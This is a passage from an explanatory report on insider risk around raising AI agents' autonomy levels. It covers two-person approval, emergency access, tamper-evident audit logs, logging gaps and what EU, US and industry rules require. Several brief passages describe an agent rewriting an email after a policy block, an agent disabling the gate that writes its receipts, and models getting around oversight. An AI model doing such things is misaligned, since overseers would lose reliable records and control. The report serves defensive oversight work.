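
### Emergency access

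NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals where safety depends on an immediate response. Most emergencies with an AI agent call for reducing its autonomy, and anyone at the payments company except the log keeper and the access administrator can demote the agent without a second approval. Emergency access is needed only when keeping review in place would cause serious harm, which is rare in a payments department. If half the reviewers are ill, the others can still correct the most urgent records and let the rest wait.

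Some agents need an exception to two-person approval. An agent that repairs a hospital's network might have to act at 3 am, when only one approver is awake. The conditions for using this exception should be strict, because a malicious approver could use it to promote the agent without a second person's approval.

| Question | Possible rule for the payments agent |
|---|---|
| Who may use it? | Either approver, but not the operator or the agent owner |
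| What can it change? | Name and address corrections only, up to "act and report" |
| How long does it last? | Four hours, after which the software restores review |
| Who learns of it? | The other approver and the log keeper, immediately |
| Who examines it afterwards? | The other approver and an auditor, by the end of the next working day |

The software has to enforce the time limit, since the person who starts an exception may go home or forget to end it. The same person should not be able to start a second period when the first runs out, because four hours is enough time to find another approver if the emergency is still going on.

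These limits keep accidental harm small. In four hours, the agent makes about 79 name and address corrections, of which one or two are wrong. Reviewers can check all 79 afterwards. They should also check whether there was a real emergency and whether the person had any connection with the suppliers whose records changed. Account numbers stay under review throughout, so a thief would gain much less from the exception.

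The company should count how often people use emergency access. Two uses in a year may be bad luck, but two in a month suggest that normal approval is too slow or that somebody is using emergency access to avoid it.

### Why people waive the rule

People often skip a second check when it gets in the way. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research in hospitals, lists frequent interruptions, high workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main reasons. Nurses also skip the check when they think the risk is low. In Amazon's retail business, some failures reportedly happened because a two-person rule for code was missing or people had bypassed it.

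Markus Nispel, a technology chief at the networking company Extreme Networks, argues in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* that approving every action can become an empty ritual and keeps companies from getting the full benefit of autonomous agents. His company has an interest in automated networks, but the studies of tired reviewers support his first claim. His argument is a good one against requiring two people to approve each of 500 daily corrections, but it applies much less to promotions, which happen a few times a year.

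At the payments company, requiring two approvers would only slightly reduce the staff time a promotion saves. If a review takes one minute, promoting the 475 daily name and address corrections while still checking a sample of 95 saves a little over six hours a day, or 570 hours over 90 days. If the two approvers spend two hours each on the proposal and the promotion starts two days later, the rule reduces the saving by about 17 hours, or 3%.

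That calculation holds only if the approvers are available. A proposal that waits three weeks because one of them is on holiday would lose over 130 hours of savings, and the owner could fairly complain. The company should therefore name a deputy for each approver and set a deadline after which the proposal passes to the deputy, but it should never treat silence as approval.

The rule should also be limited to agents that need it. An agent that tidies meeting notes can do little damage, and if its promotions need two signatures, as the payments agent's do, approvers will get used to signing without reading. One approval is enough for such an agent as long as it has no access to anything more valuable. If someone later gives it access to supplier records, its next promotion should need two approvals.

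## Audit logs that an insider cannot quietly edit

Two-person approval controls only the promotions that people submit for approval. If an engineer changes the payments agent's level directly in the database, neither approver finds out unless an audit log records the change and somebody reads the log. The log also helps an investigator work out months later who let the agent act alone and why. But people who can change the level directly can often change the log too.

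### What a promotion record holds

The record has to show exactly what the approvers agreed to. For the promotion of name and address corrections, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Payments agent |
| Action class | Name and address corrections |
| Old level | Act after approval |
| New level | Act and report |
| Proposer | Agent owner, staff number 1042 |
| Approvers | Staff number 2210, 2 March 2026, 09:15; staff number 3187, 2 March 2026, 09:52 |
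| Evidence | Independent check of 149 random corrections, no errors; link to the file and its hash |
| Configuration | Model version; hashes of the prompt, the account's permissions and the definitions of the levels |
| Took effect | 2 March 2026, 10:00 |
| Expires | 31 May 2026, 10:00 |

The configuration field is easy to leave out. By May, "the payments agent" may be a different model with a different prompt, and someone may have rewritten what "act and report" means. The hashes let an investigator confirm that saved copies of the prompt and the rules are the ones the approvers saw.

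Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, prove that a single missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. If this record named only one approver, for example, nobody could later tell whether a second person had approved. The software should therefore promote the agent only after every field is complete and the log has accepted the entry. A demotion should go ahead even if the log is down, because delaying it could do more harm than a late entry.

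The same log should include demotions, expired promotions, uses of emergency access and changes to people's roles. It should also include rejected proposals, which would show if an owner had tried four times before two approvers agreed.

### The record of what the agent did

The agent's actions need a separate record, which grows by 500 entries a day, while the promotion record may grow by a few a year. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, proposes a receipt for each action that ties together the action, its context, the decision to allow or block it, and the outcome. For the payments agent, a receipt would include the supplier, the old and new values, the request behind the change, and the approver, if any.

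The outcome matters because an agent can request a change that never happens. In the coding sessions that Khan and K S studied, 40 of 3,548 requested file changes never succeeded. A log of only the requests would show all 40 as real changes.

The log should also record blocked attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the email and then gets a person's approval. Without a record of the first attempt, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was doing ordinary work or getting around the policy.

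Each action record should also state the autonomy level that the software read just before the agent acted, which connects the two records. If an investigator finds that the agent entered a wrong account number on 9 March, when the approved level for account numbers was "act after approval", they can check the action record to see whether the software read that level or a different one.

| Level in the action record | Approval in the action record | Where to look first |
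|---|---|---|
| Act after approval | A named reviewer | The reviewer, who missed the error or allowed it on purpose |
| Act after approval | None | The software, which skipped the approval step |
| Act and report | None | Whoever changed the level without permission |

The investigator needs both records. The promotion record would look normal on its own, and the action record would show an unreviewed change but not whether the company had allowed it. The software must store the level it actually used, because if it copied the approved level from the promotion record, the two records would always agree, even after someone had tampered with the setting.

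### How a hash chain exposes an edit

An ordinary log is a file or a database table, and an administrator can change a line in it without leaving a trace. A hash chain makes such changes visible. Each entry gets a hash that depends on its own text and on the hash of the entry before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ entry_i)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses an agreed starting value, such as a string of zeros.

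Suppose an engineer promotes account-number changes without approval on 9 March and reverses the promotion the next day. The log then has three entries. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64.

| Entry | Text | Inputs to the hash | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March: names and addresses to "act and report", by the approval system | 0000 and entry 1 | 7c1e |
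| 2 | 9 March: account numbers to "act and report", by the engineer | 7c1e and entry 2 | b402 |
| 3 | 10 March: account numbers to "act after approval", by the engineer | b402 and entry 3 | 19fa |

The engineer edits entry 2 so that it names the agent owner instead of him. When an auditor recalculates the hash from 7c1e and the edited text, the result is e35d, which doesn't match the stored b402. If the engineer replaced b402 with e35d, entry 2 would pass, but entry 3 would fail because its hash was calculated using b402. Recalculating entry 3's hash with e35d gives 60a7 instead of the stored 19fa.

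If the engineer can write to the whole log, he can replace 19fa with 60a7 as well, and the chain verifies again. Rebuilding a long chain takes little more work than checking one. Khan and K S's prototype checks about 126,000 entries a second. At that speed, someone could rebuild a year of the payments agent's action records in under two seconds. Deleting the newest entries is even easier, because removing entries 2 and 3 leaves a valid chain with one entry.

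### Signatures, outside copies and checkpoints

A chain therefore protects a log only if the person who edits the log lacks something needed to rebuild the chain, or if someone else has kept evidence of the original. A digital signature provides the first kind of protection because producing one requires a secret key.

The software that Taneja and Weber describe writes a signed receipt for every check. Each receipt contains a SHA-256 hash of its own contents, a reference to the previous receipt's hash and a signature made with a key that the software's user holds. The signature is an HMAC, which uses the same key for signing and verifying, so anyone who can verify the receipts can also forge them. If the payments company used this method, the engineer must not have the key, and an auditor who only needs to read the receipts should not have it either.

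Public-key signatures avoid this problem by using one key to sign and another to verify. Nian and colleagues cite a system that checks an agent's actions before they run and writes chained records with such signatures. The system added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per action, so speed is not a good reason to omit the signatures. The signing key still has to be kept where the log's administrators can't copy it.

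*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) proposes a key that changes after every log entry. The logging machine and a separate, trusted machine start with the same secret key. After each entry, the logging machine replaces its key with a hash of that key and destroys the old one. An intruder who takes over on 9 March finds only the current key and can't work backwards to earlier ones, so he can't forge an entry from 2 March. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can recalculate all the later ones and check the whole log.

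Schneier and Kelsey state that an intruder who takes over the machine can make it write anything from then on. He can also delete old entries, although the trusted machine will detect this when the two next communicate. Their method also assumes that the machine was trustworthy at the start. A dishonest log keeper who set it up could have copied the first key.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, drop that assumption, which makes their approach better suited to guarding against insiders. They treat the logging machine as untrustworthy from the start. After each event, the machine must issue a signed commitment, a short code that fixes the entire log up to that point. Whoever submitted the event passes the commitment to auditors, who can later ask for proof that the current log still contains the same history. A log keeper who had changed that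 history could not produce the proof. At least one auditor must be honest, and the auditors must compare the commitments they receive, since otherwise the log keeper could show each of them a different history.

Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree so that proofs stay small. An ordinary chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that a log of 80 million events contains a particular event, while their tree needs three kilobytes. At 500 corrections a day, the payments agent would take about 438 years to reach 80 million events, so an ordinary chain is good enough.

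The payments company could apply the same principle by sending its outside accountant a checkpoint every evening, containing the latest hash and the number of entries. If the accountant has "three entries, 19fa" on file for 10 March, a rebuilt chain that ends in 60a7 will not match, and neither will a chain with only one entry. The engineer could still rewrite an entry before that evening's checkpoint. Promotions are rare, so the company can send an extra checkpoint immediately after each one.

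A checkpoint proves that someone changed the log but doesn't show what it originally contained. For that, the company needs a full copy that its own administrators can't alter. Keeping the copy on another server run by the same team would achieve little. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that even with an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, others still have to trust the operator if the operator runs the log. It lists outside alternatives, including trusted timestamping services and public logs like the one that records websites' security certificates.

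Taneja and Weber acknowledge that their receipts reveal edits to the history but can't stop an agent from disabling the gate that writes them. An agent that can run commands on the same machine could edit the configuration that installs the gate. Earlier receipts would still verify, but no new ones would appear. The payments agent is so busy that an hour without a record should prompt someone to check whether the logging still works.

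### Turning the log into a defence

Crosby and Wallach point out that someone has to examine a log to detect tampering in it. If the payments company opens its log only after a supplier complains, the log may help identify the culprit, but the money will probably be gone.

The easiest improvement is an immediate alert on every promotion. Promotions are too rare for people to start ignoring the messages. The alert should come from the database that stores the level, because an engineer who bypasses the promotion form also bypasses any alert that the form sends. It should go to the log keeper and, because the log keeper isn't allowed to demote the agent, to at least one person who is. When nobody is reading messages, such as at 3 am, the software could restore the last approved level automatically.

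The regular comparison of live and approved levels is a backup in case the alert fails or someone disables it. Every five minutes, a program could check that an unexpired promotion record allows the live level of each action class. It should also compare the hashes of the prompt, the permissions and the level definitions. The program should run under an account that the agent's engineers can't control, and a missing report should count as an alarm.

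This comparison can miss a short promotion. If an insider raises the level for three minutes at a random time, a check every five minutes has a 60% chance of catching it. If he knows the schedule, he can time the promotion to fall between checks. The action records cover these cases because each one includes the level in force at the time. Every night, the software can search the day's corrections for any that the agent made at a level nobody had approved.

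Neither the alert nor the nightly search can stop a quick fraud on its own. If the company also holds payments to new account numbers for three days, even the nightly search runs early enough for the company to stop the payment.

The person who reads the log should have no power to promote agents, because someone with that power may want to hide a promotion they made. The reader doesn't need permission to edit the log either. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the trusted machine can give a reviewer keys to read selected types of entry, and the reviewer can't use those keys to change anything unnoticed.

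Reading a log carefully is a poor way to find false entries, though. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one plausible change to each of 115 records of coding agents' work. Three people read each record, and by majority vote they flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. One AI model flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. The log keeper should therefore spend most of the time comparing the log with other records, not looking for entries that seem odd. An auditor can test the arrangement by promoting a copy of the agent, set up with made-up suppliers, and timing how long someone takes to respond.

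A published system prompt works like a log that thousands of outsiders read. Users of X, for example, spotted the line that an xAI employee had added to Grok's instructions. Outside readers don't depend on the company for their jobs, but they can check only what it publishes, and xAI's published prompts did not always match the live ones. The payments company would be unwise to publish its settings, because fraudsters could learn from them which changes nobody reviews. It could publish its checkpoints instead. Outsiders would learn nothing from the checkpoints at the time, but could later use them to confirm that the company had not rewritten its log.

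### Events that no log recorded

A chain can't reveal an event that never entered the log. Knowles (2026) reports such a gap in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*. From at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building agents, did not log certain changes that administrators made to an agent's sharing, authentication, logging and publication settings. During that time, an insider could have made some of those changes without leaving a log entry.

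Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's office assistant, had a similar fault that summer. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents while the audit log showed no access. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* says that Microsoft reportedly fixed the fault on 17 August 2025 and chose not to notify customers. A customer who relied on the log could have wrongly concluded that nobody had read a confidential file.

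Agents' own records have gaps too. Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found that in all of them, only the software running the agent wrote its record. They added a hash chain to one coding agent's record, then made the software omit or invent a message in each of 28 runs. The chain verified every time because it protected whatever the software had written, accurate or not.

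Some records were incomplete even though no one had tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, accepts one action per reply from the model. If a reply contains several, the tool rejects it and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records were missing actions from the model's replies, either for this reason or because the tool had rejected an invalid request. Across 365 unaltered records from five tools, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

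Ordinary crashes also lose entries. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed agents' sessions on a test system and repeatedly shut down the programs that forwarded its two logs, for 15 to 45 seconds at a time. One log missed an average of 19% of the actions and the other missed 30%. Combining both logs with a record of the system's final state still left 6.8% of the actions undetected. The shutdowns were deliberate, so the figures don't show how much a typical company loses, but they show that short interruptions can leave large gaps.

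The best remedy is a second record that neither the agent nor the team running it can write. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of everything that passed between the model and the software around it, then compared it with the agent's own record. In a test whose rules they had fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request should sign a receipt and publish it, encrypted, to a public log. For the payments company, the database could keep its own history of changes to supplier records, managed by a different team. A change in that history with no matching action record would mean that the agent's log was missing an entry or that somebody had changed the supplier's details another way.

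Numbering the changes makes gaps easy to find. If the database numbers the agent's changes to supplier records consecutively, in their own series, a day that runs from 12,001 to 12,500 should have 500 action records.

If no trustworthy counter exists, the company can estimate the number of missing actions from the overlap between two incomplete records. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Theodoro's version can be written as:

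missing from both ≈ (only in the first record × only in the second) / in both

Suppose 360 of a day's corrections appear in both the agent's log and the current supplier table. Another 90 appear only in the log, because later changes overwrote them in the table, and 40 appear only in the table. An estimated 90 × 40 / 360 = 10 corrections are missing from both, which brings the estimated total to 500.

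In Theodoro's main test, the true number of actions fell within the estimated range in 269 of 277 usable runs. Technical problems made another 23 runs unusable. The method assumes that the log is equally likely to lose an action whether or not the other record shows it. In a simulation where losses were a fifth higher for actions that the final state could not show, the estimated range contained the true number only about 19% of the time, with no sign of the error in the result. An insider who removes selected entries would break the assumption in the same way, so the estimate is useful for accidental gaps but should not reassure anyone who suspects fraud.

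### Shared accounts

Even a complete log may not show who acted. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented company that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent's log lists three emails with attachments, and its signatures verify, but the mail server shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped an entry, or an employee may have used the account. Nobody can tell which of these happened until another record shows what program sent the email.

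A separate account for the agent solves part of this problem. Errico recommends recording the person behind the request, the account the agent used, and the particular agent and session. The payments company should also ban shared logins for operators and approvers. If two approvers use one login, the promotion record can't show that two people agreed. If a colleague uses an approver's password, the record will name the wrong person.

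An approval in the agent's own log needs separate confirmation as well. In another of Zhao's cases, the agent's chat window records that a user clicked to confirm an email, but the company's authorisation server has no approval that covers it. The click does not satisfy the company's rule, which requires a server approval naming the recipient and the attachment. The payments company should likewise accept approvals only from the system that checks the approver's identity.

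### Privacy and storage

Detailed logs create a new target for insiders. Khan and K S found text that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records across 16 of the 45 coding sessions. Anyone with permission to read those logs might have been able to use them. The payments agent's action records would contain suppliers' bank details, and the company would probably keep those records for longer than it needs the details to deal with the suppliers.

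Khan and K S's own log leaves out the content of files and messages, contains none of those passwords and keys, and takes up a fifth of the space. It can show which file an agent changed and when, but that would not be enough for the payments company, where an investigator has to see the old and new account numbers. The company could encrypt those two values, let the log keeper read everything else, and release the decryption key only for an investigation.

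Personal data is hard to delete from a hash chain because removing an entry breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions, clears the encrypted contents of old entries but leaves the entries in place, so the chain still verifies. Replacing an account number with its hash would not protect it well, because an eight-digit number has only 100 million possible values and a computer can quickly hash them all to find the match. Adding a long random value to the number before hashing it prevents this, as long as the company keeps that value secret.

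Storage costs little at this scale. Taneja and Weber's software stores about 12 kilobytes per check, or roughly 2.2 gigabytes a year for 500 corrections a day. The software slowed as its records accumulated, from about 67 checks a second to fewer than 20 over the first 15,000 checks. The payments agent would take a month to make that many corrections and needs only one check every few minutes, but a company with thousands of agents would have to divide its records among several stores.

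Deleting records too early could cost more than keeping them. In ACFE's cases, payment tampering lasted a median of 13 months, so a company that kept its action records for only 90 days would usually have deleted those from the start of the fraud before discovering it. The promotion records are small enough to keep for as long as the company uses the agent and for several years afterwards.

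## What laws, standards and AI companies require

The payments company would probably not break any AI law if it let one employee raise its agent's autonomy level without telling anyone. The European Union, California and New York have passed AI laws, but these mostly cover how people oversee a running system or how developers manage extreme risks. Standards bodies and security agencies describe suitable controls in more detail, but most companies are not required to adopt them.

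### Who the EU AI Act covers, and from when

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. One group is systems for listed purposes in eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The other is products that need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices, and AI components that keep such products safe. Correcting supplier records is not a listed purpose, so the payments agent is almost certainly outside these rules.

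These requirements would cover a hiring agent. Suppose the same company has an agent that ranks job applicants and drafts rejection emails, and a recruiter approves each email before the agent sends it. Promoting the agent to a higher autonomy level would let it reject people on its own, and the applicants couldn't know that nobody had checked the decision.

None of the high-risk requirements apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to products. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, still gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

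A further exemption covers high-risk systems that a company starts using before the relevant date. The requirements apply to these systems only once somebody significantly changes their design, although public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. Changing an existing setting is hard to describe as a design change, so a company could probably install a hiring agent in November 2027, raise its autonomy level in 2028 and stay outside the high-risk rules.

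### Oversight and logs under the Act

*Article 14* in the European Commission's edition of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it in use. The provider is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight must also suit the system's risks, context and "level of autonomy".

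The article doesn't define any levels, and with one exception it doesn't require a person to approve anything beforehand. The provider of a hiring agent could argue that "act and report" complies, because a recruiter can read the report and reverse a rejection. The article also doesn't specify who may move the system from one level to another.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it. This is the Act's closest equivalent to two-person approval, but the two people review a single result, not a promotion. The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. That is a large gap, because police and border agencies are probably among the main users of this technology.

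The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to follow the provider's instructions. If the instructions for the hiring agent require a recruiter to approve every rejection, and any recruiter can switch off approval with one click, the company would struggle to show that its measures were appropriate. This is the best reason the Act gives for restricting who can promote an agent to a higher autonomy level, but it is weak. The article doesn't specify any measures, and if the provider's instructions allow every level, the deployer has no limit to enforce.

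Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who can no longer stop a rejection has lost some of that authority, even if their job description stays the same.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter how they work. This requirement does little about insiders, who are usually authorised to access the system.

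The rules on logs come closer to covering promotions. *Article 12* in the European Commission's edition requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify a possible "substantial modification". For remote biometric identification, the log must also identify the people who verified each match. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The typical payment fraud in ACFE's cases lasted longer than six months.

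### Whether a promotion is a substantial modification

If promoting an agent to a higher autonomy level counts as a substantial modification under the EU AI Act, the system legally becomes a new one and needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure that demonstrates compliance with the high-risk requirements. If the deployer made the change, the deployer also takes on the provider's duties.

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. *Recital 128* is worded slightly more broadly, covering a change that "may affect" compliance, but recitals only help to interpret the law.

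Raising an agent's autonomy level usually doesn't change its purpose. A hiring agent, for example, still screens applicants. The question is therefore whether the provider foresaw the higher level and whether compliance depended on the lower one.

| The provider's assessment of the hiring agent | Is a promotion to "act and report" a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Covered both levels and found both compliant | No, because the provider foresaw it |
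| Relied on a recruiter approving every rejection | Probably, because the promotion removes the oversight that made the system compliant |
| Did not mention levels, though the settings screen offers them | Unclear |

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, supports the second answer. CERRE's members include Apple and Microsoft. The analysis cites new functions that let a system use outside tools and "operate more autonomously" as an example of a change that can affect compliance. It also proposes that official guidance list changes to human oversight among those that may alter a system's risks.

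CERRE treats something like the third case as a grey area. In its example, a retailer's HR department uses the vendor's settings screen to lower the score an applicant needs to be shortlisted. This doesn't change the code or the training data, but it may change the system's risks. The same is true of switching off approval.

CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, which determines who has to reassess the system later. A vendor could have the "unattended" level assessed from the start, so that a customer who promotes the agent to that level would not be modifying the system. The vendor would then at least have to show that the agent complies without prior approval of its actions, but an insider at the customer's company could promote it without triggering a new assessment.

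Treating every promotion as a substantial modification would be unworkable. A company that raised an agent's autonomy level for one afternoon would need a new assessment, and so might a company that restored an old level after a false alarm. EU guidance on product rules reduces the burden a little, because it doesn't require companies to repeat tests on aspects that a change does not affect. But conformity assessments are still slow, and people can change an autonomy level in a second.

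According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk either, because it can't change what the system is for. The hiring agent is therefore high-risk even at suggest-only. The Act does let a provider classify a system as not high-risk if it only does preparatory work and poses no significant risk. A tool that summarises CVs might qualify. If somebody gives it more autonomy so that it also rejects applicants, its task changes too, and the exemption would be hard to defend.

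General-purpose agents fit these rules worst. CERRE describes an office assistant that gains the ability to plan and use tools, then takes actions in a high-risk area although nobody deployed it for that purpose. There is no conformity assessment to compare the changed assistant with, and it is unclear who would be responsible. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, so companies couldn't yet be sure how it would treat promotions.

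### Rules for developers of the most advanced models

The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Under these rules, developers of the most advanced models must address risks that include loss of human control.

AI developers can show compliance with the EU AI Act by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice or in some other way. Signatories must protect against insider threats, including sabotage by the models themselves. They must also divide four responsibilities among their staff. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists these as risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Giving ownership and assurance to different people would resemble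 the split between an agent owner and an approver. But these responsibilities concern the largest risks from a whole model, and a developer could assign all four without deciding who may change an internal agent's autonomy level.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, have nearly identical text. Delaney and colleagues explain that both require developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks from their own internal use of frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Before using a model extensively inside the company, developers must consider whether their safeguards are adequate. They must also report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

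Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A developer has to follow what it wrote, so a promise to have two people approve every promotion would become enforceable, but no developer has to make that promise. This gives cautious companies a reason to write vague plans.

### US standards and guidance for agents

The most detailed official controls are in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. US federal agencies must use it, and private companies may choose to. It predates today's agents, but several of its controls fit an agent's promotion well.

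| Control | What it requires | Where NIST includes it by default |
|---|---|---|
| Dual authorisation, AC-3(2) | Two people approve the commands or actions that the organisation selects | Nowhere |
| Separation of duties, AC-5 | The organisation identifies duties to separate and sets access to match | Moderate- and high-impact systems |
| Least privilege, AC-6 | Users and programs get only the access their tasks need | Moderate- and high-impact systems |
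| Protection of audit information, AU-9 | Nobody can read, change or delete logs without authorisation | All systems |

The catalogue also includes CM-5(4), a version of dual authorisation for changes to a system's components, which NIST likewise leaves out of its default sets. An agency can therefore run an agent in a system where a failure would be severe and still let one person approve the agent's promotion to a higher autonomy level. Ordinary change control, CM-3, applies to moderate- and high-impact systems. It requires somebody to review, approve and record the types of change that the agency has chosen to control, so it covers promotions only if the agency has included changes to the autonomy level.

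In August 2025 NIST proposed versions of the catalogue for AI systems, including separate ones for single agents and groups of agents. In February 2026 it launched an initiative on agent standards and asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions.

National cybersecurity agencies have moved faster, but they have only issued advice. The guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners doesn't specify who decides when an action needs approval, so a company could follow it and still let an agent's owner promote the agent to a higher autonomy level without anyone else's approval.

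Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework recommends limiting an agent's tools and access before deployment, and choosing checkpoints where a person must approve the agent's actions, especially irreversible ones. Moving or deleting a checkpoint in effect raises the agent's autonomy level, so a company that adopts the framework should protect the list of checkpoints as carefully as the agent itself.

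### What AI companies publish

AI developers' policies focus mainly on theft and misuse of their models. OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards that withstand malicious people inside and outside the company, according to Delaney and colleagues. Google DeepMind's framework describes measures for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. Neither statement specifies who may loosen an agent's limits.

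In its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues cite, Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders, such as employees working with a foreign intelligence service, from its current security standard because stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". That doesn't excuse failing to stop an agent's owner who switches off review to clear a backlog, because ordinary permissions would prevent it.

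Delaney and colleagues propose that developers give regulators much more detail. A report would examine whether an insider has the means, the motive and the opportunity to do harm. Under opportunity, it would include:

- the criteria for each level of access to internal models, and roughly how many people have it;
- the use of approval by several people for sensitive operations;
- the results of tests in which someone plays a malicious insider, including one with a foreign state's help.

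The part of the report on misbehaving models would also cover how much AI-written code reaches live systems without human review. That figure roughly measures autonomy, and a sudden rise could reveal an unannounced increase in an agent's autonomy level. The material on insiders would go to regulators in a confidential annex, since it could show a dishonest employee the weak points.

Under the proposal, a new system prompt or a single new tool would not trigger a report, although several small changes together can. A promotion would trigger one if it meets two tests. First, the system must pose a higher risk than any the developer has released to the public, for example because it has fewer oversight features. Second, the change must increase the system's opportunity to cause harm. The developer's earlier safety argument then no longer holds, and a new report is due within 14 days. Ending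 human review of an advanced model's actions would seem to meet both tests. But a report filed up to two weeks later informs the regulator without stopping the promotion.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, sets rules for models rather than staff. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), it ranks human control above a model's autonomy and task completion. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training and plans a revision to guide development from 2027. A model that followed this code would not raise its own autonomy level, but it would have no reason to object if an employee with the right permissions did so, because the change would look like human control.

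In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026) reports that he also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. The comparison is useful because companies already know how to limit an employee's access. It is less accurate about who grants that access, because one colleague can often remove an agent's limits but usually can't remove a new employee's signing limit.

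Cloud companies give more practical advice. AWS's *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts an agent's actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent takes "autonomous" actions alone, tells an operator about "notify" actions, and waits for a person's approval before taking "approve" actions. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at a gateway outside the agent and recording who made each oversight decision, when and why. If no reviewer is available, the approval request should go to someone else or fall back to a safe default.

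This is good advice on running an agent at a given level, but it doesn't cover how a company should control moves between tiers. The tiers are rules in a policy file, so an employee who can edit the file can move bank account changes from "approve" to "autonomous". The log of oversight decisions would then contain fewer decisions but no record of the edit, so the payments company would need a separate log of edits to the policy.

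### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Status | Does it define levels? | Must someone approve a promotion? | Must two people? | Must a log record it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | No | Only a new assessment, if it is a substantial modification | No | Yes, if it could lead to a substantial modification |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Binding on frontier developers, in New York from January 2027 | No | Only if the developer's own plan requires it | Only if the plan does | Only if the plan does |
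| NIST SP 800-53 | Binding on US federal agencies, voluntary for others | No | Yes, if the agency puts the level under change control | Optional | Yes, on the same condition |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | No | No | No | No |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Voluntary | No fixed scale | People decide, but it leaves open who | Left open | Not specifically |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | No fixed scale | Not specifically | Not specifically | Not specifically |
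| AWS | Voluntary | Yes, three tiers | No | No | No, only decisions about actions |
| Delaney and colleagues | Proposal | No | No | Developers report whether they use it | Sometimes a report to the regulator |

NIST's catalogue comes closest to covering every part of a promotion, but only if an organisation selects the optional controls. The AI Act has more legal force, but it applies to promotions only through a definition that lawmakers wrote with products in mind.

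### Whether the law should require promotion controls

The main reason to require these controls is that the people harmed often have no say. A rejected applicant can't inspect the hiring agent's settings, and a supplier can't see who may change its account number. The company loses less than they do, so it has less reason to pay for a second approver.

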